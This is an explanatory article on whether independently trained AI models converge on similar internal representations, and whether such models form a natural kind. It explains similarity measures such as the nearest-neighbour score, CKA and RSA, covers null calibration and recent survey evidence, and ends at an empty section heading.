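# Similar internal representations in independently trained AI models, and whether they mark a natural kind

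## The question and the ideas it needs

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Today's best-known AI models, which write text, label photographs or predict the structure of proteins, are neural networks. Since the mid-2010s, researchers comparing the insides of such networks have repeatedly found that networks built by different teams, with different designs and data, represent their inputs in similar ways. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes the representations found in the early comparisons as "often similar, though far from identical". Researchers have found similarities even between models trained only on pictures and models trained only on text. Some researchers say the similarity grows as models improve, and *The Platonic Representation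 Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

If the resemblance is real, the next question is whether the models that share it form a genuine group, as samples of gold do, or only a convenient list. The answer affects what anyone can infer about a new model from earlier ones, and it bears on some views about which beings count as persons. Whether the resemblance is real and whether it marks a genuine group are both far from settled. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the 2024 paper, told Quanta Magazine that half the community considers its claim obvious and the other half considers it obviously wrong.

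### What a representation is and where it comes from

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers in this new list are the activations of the layer's artificial neurons, and the whole list is the layer's representation of the network's input. Huh and colleagues define a representation as a function, f: X → ℝⁿ, which assigns a vector of n numbers to every input in some domain X. In modern models, n runs into the thousands. Each layer has its own representation of the word "dog", so a claim that two models represent dogs alike must specify which layers are being compared. The choice of layers matters. In a 2015 experiment that Huh and colleagues review, Lenc and Vedaldi found that the early layers of image networks were more interchangeable than the later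 ones.

A toy case, with invented numbers, shows what researchers compare. Two small networks receive the same four words, and one layer of each produces these lists:

| Word | Network A (two neurons) | Network B (three neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 8, 1 | 0, 2, 7 |
| wolf | 9, 1 | 0, 2, 9 |
| cat | 8, 3 | 0, 3, 7 |
| jellyfish | 1, 9 | 9, 0, 0 |

We can compare the two networks by looking at the distances between items within each one. Comparing the entries one by one wouldn't help, because the lists differ in length and the first neuron of A has no particular connection with the first neuron of B. In A, "dog" lies 1 unit from "wolf", 2 from "cat" and more than 10 from "jellyfish". In B, it lies 1 unit from "cat", 2 from "wolf" and more than 11 from "jellyfish". So the three mammals are close together and the jellyfish is far away in both networks, but a dog is more like a wolf in A and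 more like a cat in B. Ilia Sucholutsky, a researcher at New York University, calls this sort of comparison measuring "the similarity of similarities".

A network develops such lists during training, which typically begins with random weights. A training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this for example after example, many millions of times. For a language model, the task is usually to predict the next piece of a text. "Dog" and "wolf" occur in many of the same sentences, so weights that give the two words similar lists reduce the error, because what works for one word then works for the other. The linguist John Rupert Firth stated the principle more than sixty years ago: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." The organisation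 that training produces is the model's learned structure.

An untrained network also has representations. Its random weights turn each input into a list of numbers, and nearly identical inputs often produce nearly identical lists. Some structure therefore exists before any learning, which makes almost every similarity score harder to interpret.

### A level of similarity is not a trend

Discussions of this subject often conflate two claims. One is that models currently have a certain level of similarity. The other is that models become more similar as they grow larger or more capable, a trend usually called convergence. Either claim can be true without the other. If a pair of small models scores 0.40 on some measure of similarity and a pair of large models also scores 0.40, the models are quite similar but are not converging. If the small pair scores 0.02 and the large pair scores 0.08, the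 models are converging but still have little in common.

The two also differ in real data. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected similarity scores for effects of model size. After the correction, the upward trend largely disappeared in measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs at once, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained, even between image models and language models. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, accept the correction but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. In their tests, models converge on which inputs are related to which, both across the whole arrangement and among near neighbours, but converge much less on the exact distances. The word "convergence" adds to the confusion. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*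 (2026) treats the evidence for convergence between models as already overwhelming, yet finds that similarity rises with performance only on a measure of neighbour overlap.

Whether models form a group depends more on how similar they are now than on whether they are becoming more similar. Zinc atoms form a group because of what they already share, and nobody expects them to grow more alike. A trend toward greater similarity would add a reason to expect the same structure, perhaps more of it, in models that do not exist yet. But if models have almost nothing in common now, such a trend does not yet make them a group.

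### Three ways to sort the same systems

Researchers can group AI systems by lineage, architecture or learned structure. Lineage means that one model's weights come from another's through copying, merging or fine-tuning (further training a finished model on a narrower task). Architecture is the network's design before training, such as the transformer, which most language models use. Learned structure is how the trained network organises its inputs.

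Grouping models by lineage, architecture or learned structure can give different results, as some of the models that Huh and colleagues compared show. They included CLIP, an OpenAI image model trained on pictures with their captions, and a copy of CLIP fine-tuned to classify images. They also included DINOv2, a Meta image model trained without captions, and a range of language models trained on text. By lineage, the fine-tuned copy descends from CLIP, while DINOv2 and the language models are unrelated to either. By architecture, at least on a coarse classification, they are all transformers. In learned structure, CLIP aligned more closely with the language models than the other image models did, and the fine-tuned copy lost some of that alignment. Closely related models can therefore differ in learned structure, which is what interests researchers here, although this doesn't mean that CLIP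 is more like a language model than like its fine-tuned copy.

Materials science offers a recent case in the opposite direction. Researchers there use machine-learned interatomic potentials, which are models that predict the forces between atoms. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a comparison of seven leading models that separate teams developed with different designs and data. The models represent the surroundings of atoms in strikingly similar ways and preserve the same chemical relationships, including the trends of the periodic table. Classifying the models by learned structure would therefore group them together, even though classifying them by lineage or architecture would separate them.

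A model's lineage need not branch like a family tree. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, joins an existing image model to an existing language model with a small network, so it has two parents of quite different types.

Biologists also use more than one system of classification. They group organisms by ancestry when they study descent and breeding, and by ecological role for other purposes. Grouping by role puts fungi, worms and some bacteria together because they all consume decomposing matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* uses this example to introduce a dispute between philosophers who think only one such system can be correct and those who allow several. There may also be more than one sound way to group AI systems, but that would not settle whether learned structure provides one of them.

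### What separates a natural kind from a list

A lamp, a melon and a train ticket that one person bought on Tuesday have a property in common, but we can't use it to infer anything else about them. If the melon turns out to be overripe, for example, we learn nothing about the lamp.

Every sample of gold has the same atomic structure, which accounts for its colour and malleability. A chemist who finds that one sample dissolves in mercury at room temperature can expect all the others to do the same. Gold illustrates the basic idea of a natural kind, which is that its members share properties for a common reason, so what someone learns from a few members carries over to others. Philosophers call a property projectable when it supports inferences of this sort.

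Sharing a property is not enough to make things a natural kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) repeats John Stuart Mill's example of white things, which do not form a kind. Jade is a subtler example, because it looks like one mineral but the name covers two distinct ones. Two networks with a high similarity score could likewise look the same because of different causes.

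Some groupings carry over to new cases and others do not, and even a perfect record of past observations is not enough to tell which will. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show this. In one version, something is grue if it is green and first observed before 2050, or blue and first observed later. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but it would be unreasonable to expect emeralds first observed in 2051 to be blue.

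Chemical elements also have sharp boundaries. A chlorine atom has seventeen protons and an argon atom has eighteen, and no element falls between them. Some philosophers think every natural kind must have boundaries like this. Others think that requirement is too strict, because it would exclude much of what biology and psychology study.

Similar representations could mark a natural kind even though people make AI models. The word "natural" in "natural kind" describes the grouping rather than its members' origin, and the elements chemists have made in laboratories are as good candidates for natural kinds as any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, leaves open whether a chemical kind counts as natural if all its instances are artificial.

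### Why the grouping matters for personhood

On the kind-membership view, a being's personhood depends on the kind of thing it is, not on what it can do as an individual. Lee and George (2008), in *The Nature and Basis of Human Dignity*, defend this view for human beings. They argue that infants and people with severe cognitive impairments are persons because they have a rational nature, a natural capacity for thought and free choice, even if they cannot exercise it. Being human is therefore enough for full moral worth, but the criterion is having a rational nature, and another species that had one would deserve the same respect. Part of the view's appeal is that its main rival, which makes full moral status depend on sophisticated mental capacities, denies that status to infants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* sets out the objection that infants'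 status may then be no higher than that of dogs and rabbits. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, denies that individuals get their moral standing from their kind. He argues that a trait that is typical of a kind, but not necessary for belonging to it, is not part of the kind's nature, so an individual who lacks the trait does not acquire it by membership. He adds that the kind-membership reasoning could also lower an individual's standing. Suppose that human beings in general carry original sin and deserve Hell for it, but one woman does not carry it. If the nature of the kind settles how she should fare, she deserves Hell too.

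Applied to AI, the view makes a model's standing depend on which group counts as its kind. A weak language model that fails at most reasoning tasks could be grouped by architecture, lineage or learned structure. Architecture groups it with the strongest language models, but also with a transformer that only labels photographs. Lineage may group it with a much more capable parent. Learned structure groups it with whichever models organise their inputs as it does, and there may be few of those. If one of these groups were a rational kind, meaning a kind whose members are by nature the sort of thing that reasons, the weak model might gain a standing that its own performance would not justify.

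Lee and George insist that the criterion for moral worth must not vary in degree, because otherwise some human beings would have more moral worth than others. But similarity scores vary in degree by construction. Anyone who wanted to use them to define a rational kind would have to find a sharp boundary underlying the scores or give up that requirement.

Some would reject the argument at an earlier step. Ramelow (2025), in *Can Machines be People, Too?*, works in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas and argues that machines lack the being, consciousness and unity that belong to human nature. If he is right, similar activations cannot make up for that lack. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* takes the contrary position that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. On this view, the grouping has no moral weight of its own, though it might still be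 evidence about what a particular system is like.

### Four questions to put to the evidence

Unrelated networks can score above zero on similarity measures by chance, which Gröger and colleagues trace to two sources. First, several common measures give unrelated representations a positive score when the lists of activations are long compared with the number of test inputs. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two thirty-layer networks have 900 pairs of layers, so the highest score can look meaningful even if all 900 arose by chance. Larger models usually have longer lists and more layers, so chance alone can make similarity appear to rise with model size. Researchers can correct for this by shuffling the inputs, so that one network's activations for "dog" are paired with the other's for "jellyfish". The score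 that remains after shuffling shows how much similarity to expect by chance.

Two models may be similar without having learned the similarity independently. One may be a copy of the other, or their shared design might produce the similarity even with random weights. The test material can also be responsible. Alexei Efros, a Berkeley computer scientist who advised three of the 2024 paper's four authors, points out that its Wikipedia pictures and captions carried much the same information by design, whereas most of what people encounter does not translate so easily between image and text. Models trained on the same data can also learn the same quirks of that data. Shared quirks are a less likely explanation when the models learned from different types of data.

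If a shared structure is projectable, then one found in six models should also appear in a seventh that played no part in the discovery, and should let us predict something further about that model. In a possible early example, Huh and colleagues found that language models whose representations were closer to those of DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. Findings also need to generalize across inputs, and Christopher Wolfram, who has studied representational similarity in language models at the University of Chicago, warns that a result from one dataset may not hold on a more unusual one.

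The group also has no clear boundary. Similarity scores show no obvious break like the gap between chlorine and argon, and a cut-off of 0.3 admits different models from a cut-off of 0.2. The group may also extend beyond AI. Huh and colleagues review studies that found substantial alignment between neural networks and brain activity. If that alignment counts, a group based on similar representations includes some animals, and excluding them would require a reason other than similarity.

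## How similarity between representations is measured

A good similarity measure gives the same score after a change that doesn't affect what a network does. Suppose an engineer swaps the two neurons of network A in the toy case, along with the weights into and out of them. The network computes exactly what it did before, but its list for "dog" now reads 1, 8 instead of 8, 1. Comparing the network with its rearranged copy number by number would wrongly show a large difference.

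### From activations to relations

Each list of activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point. A layer with two neurons places every input on a plane, and a layer with thousands of neurons places it in a space with thousands of dimensions. Rotating the cloud of points changes their coordinates but not the distances between them, so the rotated cloud arguably contains the same information.

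*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of measures by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), lists six groups of changes to a representation that researchers have treated as making no difference. They range from reordering the neurons to any reversible combination of rotating, shifting and stretching. Researchers disagree about how many of these changes to disregard. One argument for disregarding every reversible linear change is that the network's next layer could reverse it. But if all such changes are disregarded, almost any two representations count as equivalent when a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs. Even rotation can matter, because some word models have an axis that runs from "dark" to "bright", and a rotation would destroy its meaning.

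Outputs are easier to compare than internal representations. If two networks sort photographs into the same hundred categories, the score for "cat" means the same thing in both. But two networks can give the same answers using different representations, so matching outputs don't show that the representations match.

Researchers usually solve this, as in the toy case, by comparing the relations among each network's representations of the same inputs. Six inputs give a six-by-six table of how close each representation is to every other, however many neurons the network has. The "dog" row of one network's table corresponds to the "dog" row of the other's, so researchers can compare the tables directly. To compare an image model with a language model, they treat a picture and its caption as the same input.

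### The mutual nearest-neighbour score

The mutual nearest-neighbour score depends only on which inputs lie closest to which. For each input i, let N_A(i) be the set of its k nearest neighbours in network A and N_B(i) the set in network B. With n inputs, the score is

score = (1/n) × Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The vertical bars denote the number of neighbours the two sets share. The score is 1 if every input has the same neighbours in both networks and 0 if no input has any of the same neighbours in both.

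The table below adds salmon and squid to the four words used earlier, again with invented numbers. It lists each word's two nearest neighbours (k = 2) by straight-line distance.

| Input | Network A | Network B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 8, 1 | 0, 2, 7 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| wolf | 9, 1 | 0, 2, 9 | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 |
| cat | 8, 3 | 0, 3, 7 | dog, wolf | dog, salmon | 1 |
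| salmon | 4, 6 | 1, 4, 6 | squid, jellyfish | cat, dog | 0 |
| squid | 2, 8 | 8, 1, 1 | jellyfish, salmon | jellyfish, salmon | 2 |
| jellyfish | 1, 9 | 9, 0, 0 | squid, salmon | squid, salmon | 2 |

In the salmon row, the two nearest neighbours in A are squid, at a distance of 2.8, and jellyfish, at 4.2. Cat is next, at 5. In B the two nearest are cat, at 1.7, and dog, at 2.4. Network A groups salmon with the other sea animals, while B groups it with the other vertebrates. Across all the inputs, the two networks share 9 of a possible 12 neighbours, so the score is 9/12, or 0.75.

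The score depends only on which items are in each set of nearest neighbours, not on their order or how far away they are. The dog row gets full credit even though dog's nearest neighbour is wolf in A and cat in B. Squid and salmon are about 3 units apart in A and 9 in B, but this doesn't affect the score because salmon is among squid's two nearest neighbours in both.

Huh and colleagues used this score with k = 10 to compare image and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures. They had first tried CKA, the measure described next, and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same type. They preferred the neighbour score because CKA depends on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and they doubted that this mattered. The argument is reasonable, but they changed measures after the first showed little, so it matters whether other measures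 agree.

### Linear CKA and RSA

CKA, or centred kernel alignment, compares the whole arrangement of inputs. Let X be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same for the other network. Subtracting each column's average gives the centred tables X_c and Y_c. Linear CKA, the commonest version, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖X_cᵀY_c‖² / (‖X_cᵀX_c‖ × ‖Y_cᵀY_c‖)

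The raised T means that the table's rows and columns are swapped, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The top line can be calculated from relations among inputs alone, even though X_cᵀY_c pairs every neuron of one network with every neuron of the other. Multiplying two inputs' centred activations neuron by neuron and adding up the products gives a measure of how alike the inputs are within that network. Doing this for all pairs of inputs produces one table for each network, and the top line equals the sum of the two tables' entry-by-entry products. The bottom line keeps the result between 0 and 1.

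RSA, or representational similarity analysis, came to AI from neuroscience. It takes the n(n−1)/2 distances between pairs of inputs in each network and asks whether they rank in the same order:

RSA(X, Y) = ρ(D_X, D_Y)

Here D_X and D_Y are the two lists of distances, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. The six animals give 15 distances per network. The wolf and the jellyfish are farthest apart in both networks, but the closest pairs differ.

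Linear CKA and RSA are both about 0.84 for the six animals, but this match is a coincidence of the invented numbers. The measures respond to different changes, so a score on one has no fixed equivalent on another. The next table shows which changes to one network's representation affect each score. Distances are straight-line unless otherwise noted.

| Change | Neighbour score | Linear CKA | RSA |
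|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Rotating or reflecting the whole cloud | no effect | no effect | no effect, but can matter with correlation-based distances |
| Multiplying every number by the same factor | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Shifting every point by the same amount | no effect, but can matter if closeness means a small angle | no effect | no effect, but can matter with angle-based distances |
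| Changing distances but not their order | no effect | can matter | no effect |
| Moving far-apart inputs while all neighbours stay the same | no effect | can matter | can matter |
| Stretching the cloud in one direction | can matter | can matter | can matter |

Huh and colleagues show that CKA's main sum equals the neighbour score, up to a constant factor, if it includes only pairs that are near neighbours in both networks and treats all such pairs as equally similar.

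### Which measure to trust

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 similarity measures on networks for images, language and graphs (data about connected items, such as papers that cite one another). Nobody knows the true similarity of two trained networks, so they built cases in which some comparisons should score higher than others. In one test, they trained some networks on correct labels and others on partly or wholly random labels. A good measure should score two networks from the same group as more similar than two from different groups. Other tests varied the misleading clues in the training data, or checked whether layers close together in a network scored as more similar than layers far apart. Two others checked whether similarity scores tracked differences in accuracy and in individual predictions.

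No measure was best for all three kinds of data. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity ranked first for images. It is closely related to the neighbour score, and divides the number of shared neighbours by the total number of distinct neighbours found across both networks. RSA did not stand out overall. Results on the same test also varied between networks. CKA and Jaccard similarity both separated the label groups perfectly with one image network, but with BERT, a language model from 2018, they scored 0.59 and 0.35, where 1 is perfect.

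These results are a reason to distrust any finding that rests on one measure. They are weaker evidence about comparisons between image and language models, because Klabunde and colleagues compared only the last layers of networks of the same type. Their tests also depend on the assumption that networks trained differently end up with different representations, and they acknowledge that they could not fully control what the networks learned.

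### How width and depth raise scores

Unrelated networks can get higher similarity scores when their lists of activations are long or when researchers search for the best-matching layers. Gröger and colleagues calculated how large these increases are.

A layer's width is its number of neurons. Take two layers with d_x and d_y neurons whose activations are unrelated. The covariance between a neuron in one and a neuron in the other, which measures how far they rise and fall together, should be zero on average. In a sample of n inputs it will be slightly above or below zero by luck. CKA squares these covariances, so the positive and negative errors can't cancel. If the neurons within each layer are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1, each squared covariance averages 1/(n−1). There are d_x × d_y pairs of neurons, so the expected total, called the cross-covariance energy, is

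d_x d_y / (n−1)

If two unrelated layers of 1,024 neurons each are compared on 1,024 inputs, the squared correlations between their neurons add up to about 1,025 rather than zero. CKA divides this sum by a quantity that also grows with layer width, but more slowly when the layers are narrow relative to the number of inputs. Two unrelated narrow layers of width d compared on n inputs therefore score roughly d/n by chance, or about 0.1 for 100 neurons and 1,000 inputs. In simulations with wider layers, CKA between unrelated representations approached 0.8.

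Width also inflates scores when the networks do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove that, in a simple case where the true CKA is fixed below 1, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers grow wider without limit and the number of inputs stays the same. This happens because random points in a space with very many dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart, so any two sets of them look alike. Using more inputs fixes this only if their number stays much larger than the width.

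Depth raises scores because researchers seldom know which layers of two models should correspond, and so search all the pairs. For models with L_A and L_B layers there are M = L_A × L_B comparisons. If the chance scores average μ and have a typical spread of σ, the expected maximum is at most

μ + C σ √(log M)

where C is a constant. The bound grows slowly. Going from two layers in each model to 128 raises M from 4 to 16,384, but the second term by a factor of only about 2.6. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effective number of comparisons further. But the effect adds to that of width, because wide layers raise every chance score and deep models supply more of them.

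Width affects the neighbour score much less. If two networks are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one network has a probability of k/(n−1) of also being a neighbour in the other, where n is the number of inputs. The expected score is therefore k/(n−1), or about 0.0098 for k = 10 and n = 1,024. The formula doesn't include the number of neurons, and researchers can hold k constant across models, whereas a model's width is set by its designers. Taking the best of many layer pairs still raises the neighbour score. RSA's chance level also stays near zero as layers widen, because a correlation can be positive or negative.

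A low chance level requires many inputs. For the six animals it is 2/5, or 0.4, which makes the score of 0.75 less impressive.

### Null calibration

Formulas for the chance level hold only under assumptions that real activations may violate. Null calibration, which Gröger and colleagues introduced for this purpose, estimates it from the data. The procedure works with any measure:

1. Compute the similarity score for the correctly paired inputs. If the study reports the best match over all layers, compute that best match.
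2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one model, using the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Compute the score again in exactly the same way, including the search for the best layer pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
5. Pool the shuffled scores with the original one, sort them and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles it is the 191st of 201 values.
6. Rescale the original score s, setting anything below the threshold to zero:

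calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

The correction should include the search for the best-matching layer pair, because correcting each pair separately and then picking the best still inflates the result. The rescaling assumes a measure with a maximum of 1 and leaves a perfect score unchanged.

Suppose an image model and a language model have a neighbour score of 0.16, and the threshold is 0.02. The calibrated score is (0.16 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02), or about 0.14. The correction is small because little of the score was due to chance. A CKA score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.35 would fall to 0.05/0.65, or about 0.08, which is lower than the calibrated neighbour score even though the raw CKA score was higher.

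The six animals have only 720 possible orderings, few enough to check them all. The average score is 0.4, which matches the formula. The highest score is 0.75, which occurs in 72 of the orderings, so chance alone produces it one time in ten. The threshold at the 95% level is therefore also 0.75, and the calibrated score is zero. Six inputs are too few to show that the resemblance between the two toy networks is more than luck.

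Shuffling is a valid test only if the inputs are interchangeable. If a test set contains ten photographs of each of a hundred dogs, shuffling the photographs individually separates those of the same dog, and the resulting threshold may be wrong. Researchers then have to shuffle in a way that keeps each dog's photographs together.

Gröger and colleagues checked the method on artificial data. Unrelated representations passed the threshold no more than 5% of the time, as intended, and the method still detected shared structure once it was strong enough. The results for CKA closely matched those of an existing mathematical correction.

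### What calibration leaves open

A calibrated score above zero means that two models agree more than chance would explain about how the same inputs relate to one another. It doesn't show that training produced the agreement, because shuffling removes all agreement that depends on matching inputs, including any that comes from the inputs themselves. Two nearly identical photographs are likely to be neighbours in almost any network, trained or not, and that agreement would still raise the calibrated score. In one check by Gröger and colleagues, unrelated random networks that received the same inputs scored zero after calibration, but those inputs were random numbers, without the near-duplicates and clusters of a real photograph collection.

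A similarity score above chance is little evidence of how alike two models are, because with enough inputs even a faint resemblance will beat chance. All 204 pairs of image and language models that Gröger and colleagues tested scored above chance, both on measures that compare the whole arrangement of representations and on measures that compare each input's nearest neighbours.

Only the ends of the score's range have a clear meaning. Zero means no more similarity than the threshold allows, and 1 means perfect agreement on whatever the measure compares. There is no standard for how much similarity a score of 0.14 represents, or for how high a score must be for two representations to count as the same. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that similarity has no ground-truth scale. Klabunde and colleagues trace the difficulty to the many ways in which networks can differ, such as accuracy, robustness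 or reliance on texture rather than shape. Networks that are similar in one respect may differ greatly in another, which illustrates Nelson Goodman's point that similarity means little until someone says in what respect. A practical test such as model stitching, which joins part of one network to part of another, instead checks whether the combination works.

The amount of similarity also depends on how much disagreement a researcher is willing to overlook. You and colleagues made this explicit with a version of the neighbour score that gives less credit to a shared neighbour when the two models disagree about its distance. A setting t controls the tolerance:

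credit = exp(−|log(distance in A) − log(distance in B)| / t)

Suppose that, after the distances are put on a common scale, a shared neighbour is twice as far away in one model as in the other. It gets full credit on the ordinary neighbour score, half credit at t = 1 (the most tolerant of the highlighted settings), and almost none at t = 0.01. Calibration can set the zero point for each version, but it doesn't determine which one a researcher should use.

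## Surveys of trained models

Much of the evidence that AI models resemble one another comes from surveys. Researchers give the same inputs to networks that other people have trained, then score the similarity of each pair. A survey can cover far more models than anyone could afford to train for an experiment, but the researchers cannot control how developers built them.

### The comparisons behind the hypothesis

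Comparing models with one another tests only part of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It can show whether more capable models are more alike, including when image models are compared with language models. Showing that what they share is a model of reality would require comparing them with the world.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models that differed in architecture, training objective and training data. They grouped the models by how many tasks each solved in the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, which tests how well a model's representations carry over to new image tasks. They then calculated the average neighbour score within each group, using photographs of places. Groups that solved more tasks had higher averages, meaning that their models' representations were more alike.

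The result fits the hypothesis, but it also fits more mundane explanations. Strong image models are often larger than weak ones and trained on more images, so they may be more alike in size and training data as well as in competence.

Huh and colleagues also compared image models with language models, giving the image models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models only the captions. They measured language ability by how well a model predicted ordinary web text. The better a language model did this, the more its neighbours among the captions matched an image model's neighbours among the pictures, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better image models also aligned more closely with language models.

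The highest score was about 0.16, meaning that on average 1.6 of a picture's ten nearest pictures had captions among the ten nearest to its own caption. The number expected by chance is about 0.1. Huh and colleagues asked whether a score of 0.16 shows strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain, but they did not answer the question.

One possible reason for the low alignment score between vision and language models is that captions omit most of what a picture contains. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tested this using pictures with very detailed captions, which a language model summarised at several lengths. Longer captions gave higher alignment. The paper suggests that the information two types of data share may limit how far models of each can align, and says that this limit might or might not matter in practice.

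### What calibration did to the trend

Gröger and colleagues repeated the image and language comparison with null calibration, using 12 language models and 17 image models (204 pairs). For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language models' ability, before and after calibration.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
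| Linear CKA | whole arrangement | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in bias correction | whole arrangement | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | how well one cloud of points can be rotated onto the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour score, 10 neighbours | near neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, 100 neighbours | near neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs, because that measure is expensive to calibrate.

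The trend among near neighbours clearly survives calibration. Whether the trend in the whole arrangement disappears, as Gröger and colleagues conclude, depends on the measure. A correlation of 0.45 is much weaker than 0.86 but still positive, whereas the bias-corrected version of CKA shows no trend. A correlation measures how consistently similarity rises with ability, not how much it rises. With 100 neighbours the correlation is still 0.79, although the scores level off among the larger models.

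The researchers also tried a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs lying very close together, which makes it sensitive to exact distances. For most pairs of models, the result was no better than chance. The models therefore matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how close those neighbours were. On this basis, the researchers proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships. This is weaker than the Platonic claim, because two models can have the same neighbours for each input and still differ in the overall arrangement.

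A further test paired the language models with models trained on video. CKA again showed no trend after calibration. The neighbour score rose with language ability, but only for the two largest of the four video models. The smaller two seemed to limit alignment however good the language model was.

### Enlarging the comparison set

These comparisons all used about a thousand inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too few to reveal fine structure. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car, so an image model and a language model will both pick it. In a collection of millions, the models might make different but reasonable choices, with the image model picking a car photographed from the same angle and the language model picking a caption that names the same make of car.

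To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pictures and captions and looked for their neighbours in much larger collections, first a million pairs from Wikipedia and then 15 million from the web. They first removed duplicates, which would match trivially. Their main comparison was between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of a Meta language model. With ten neighbours, the score fell from 0.135 in the small set to 0.008 in the largest, meaning that the models shared an average of 1.35 and 0.08 of each picture's ten neighbours. With only the nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. In the examples they inspected, most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

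A score could fall this way simply because the task gets harder as candidates are added. Pairs of models trained on the same type of data provide a check on this explanation. As the collection grew, two sizes of OpenLLaMA kept a single-neighbour score between 0.59 and 0.62, and two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. Agreement within these pairs is unsurprising because the models are closely related. DINOv2 and CLIP are a more informative pair because their training recipes differ, and they agreed less than the related pairs. Still, no same-type score fell by more than about half, while the score between image and language models fell roughly fiftyfold.

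The drop also persisted through several changes to the procedure. Koepke and colleagues chose the best-matching layers separately at each size, applied null calibration, and substituted larger models and models from other families. They also had a Google model write new descriptions of about 500 words for nearly all of the million Wikipedia pictures. The longer descriptions raised the scores at every size but did not stop the decline.

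Even 0.008 is thousands of times the value expected by chance with 15 million candidates. Koepke and colleagues accept that the models share something. But they argue that beating chance is the wrong standard for convergence on one representation, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail, however many candidates there were.

The score stayed steady when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%. In a collection of a million, that means counting 10,000 neighbours rather than ten. In similar comparisons of language models with video and audio models, on collections of up to 100,000, the score also fell as the collection grew if the number of neighbours was fixed, and stayed steady if the share was fixed.

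In another experiment, they started with a dataset of one picture per caption and gradually added more, up to twelve per caption. The ten-neighbour score fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA and RSA barely changed. The score fell because the extra pictures became one another's nearest neighbours in the image model, and the language model had no matching group. So a tenfold fall in the neighbour score doesn't by itself show that two models organise the world differently. That interpretation of the 15-million result is plausible because of the same-type comparisons.

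### Whether newer language models continue the trend

If alignment rises with ability, as Huh and colleagues proposed, later and stronger language models should align with image models better than the 2024 ones did. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models, 19 from the original study and 36 newer ones, using the original 1,024 pictures and captions.

They fitted a straight line to the 19 original models, relating alignment with DINOv2 to performance on a benchmark, and used it to predict the newer models' alignment. The table reports the quality of these predictions as R². A value of 1 means every prediction was exact, 0 means the line did no better than assigning every new model the new models' average alignment, and a negative value means it did worse.

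| Benchmark | What it tests | R² for the newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | predicting text | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | common sense | 0.30 |
| ARC | science questions | −0.58 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | logical reasoning | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | arithmetic problems | −1.75 |

On the four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the newer models scored higher than the old ones without aligning any better with DINOv2. The trend towards better alignment partly continued on the other two, which are closer to the task that language models train on. But the predictions failed on all six benchmarks when Koepke and colleagues used calibrated CKA or RSA instead of the neighbour score.

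Many of the newer models had been trained further after learning to predict text, for instance to follow instructions or to reason step by step. This might have raised their benchmark results without changing how they arrange captions. But the line also failed for newer models without this extra training, which weakens that explanation. A related one remains possible, because developers can also put more mathematics into the original training text, and getting better at arithmetic would not obviously change which Wikipedia captions a model represents as similar.

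The image models could also be what limits alignment. All of the comparisons used DINOv2, in four sizes, and Koepke and colleagues left for later work what happens when language and image models improve together. Surveys like this also leave out the leading commercial systems, because researchers can't read their internal activations. The results therefore show that alignment with one family of image models has levelled off among openly available language models, but that plateau may not be permanent.

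### Whether the shared structure is local or coarse

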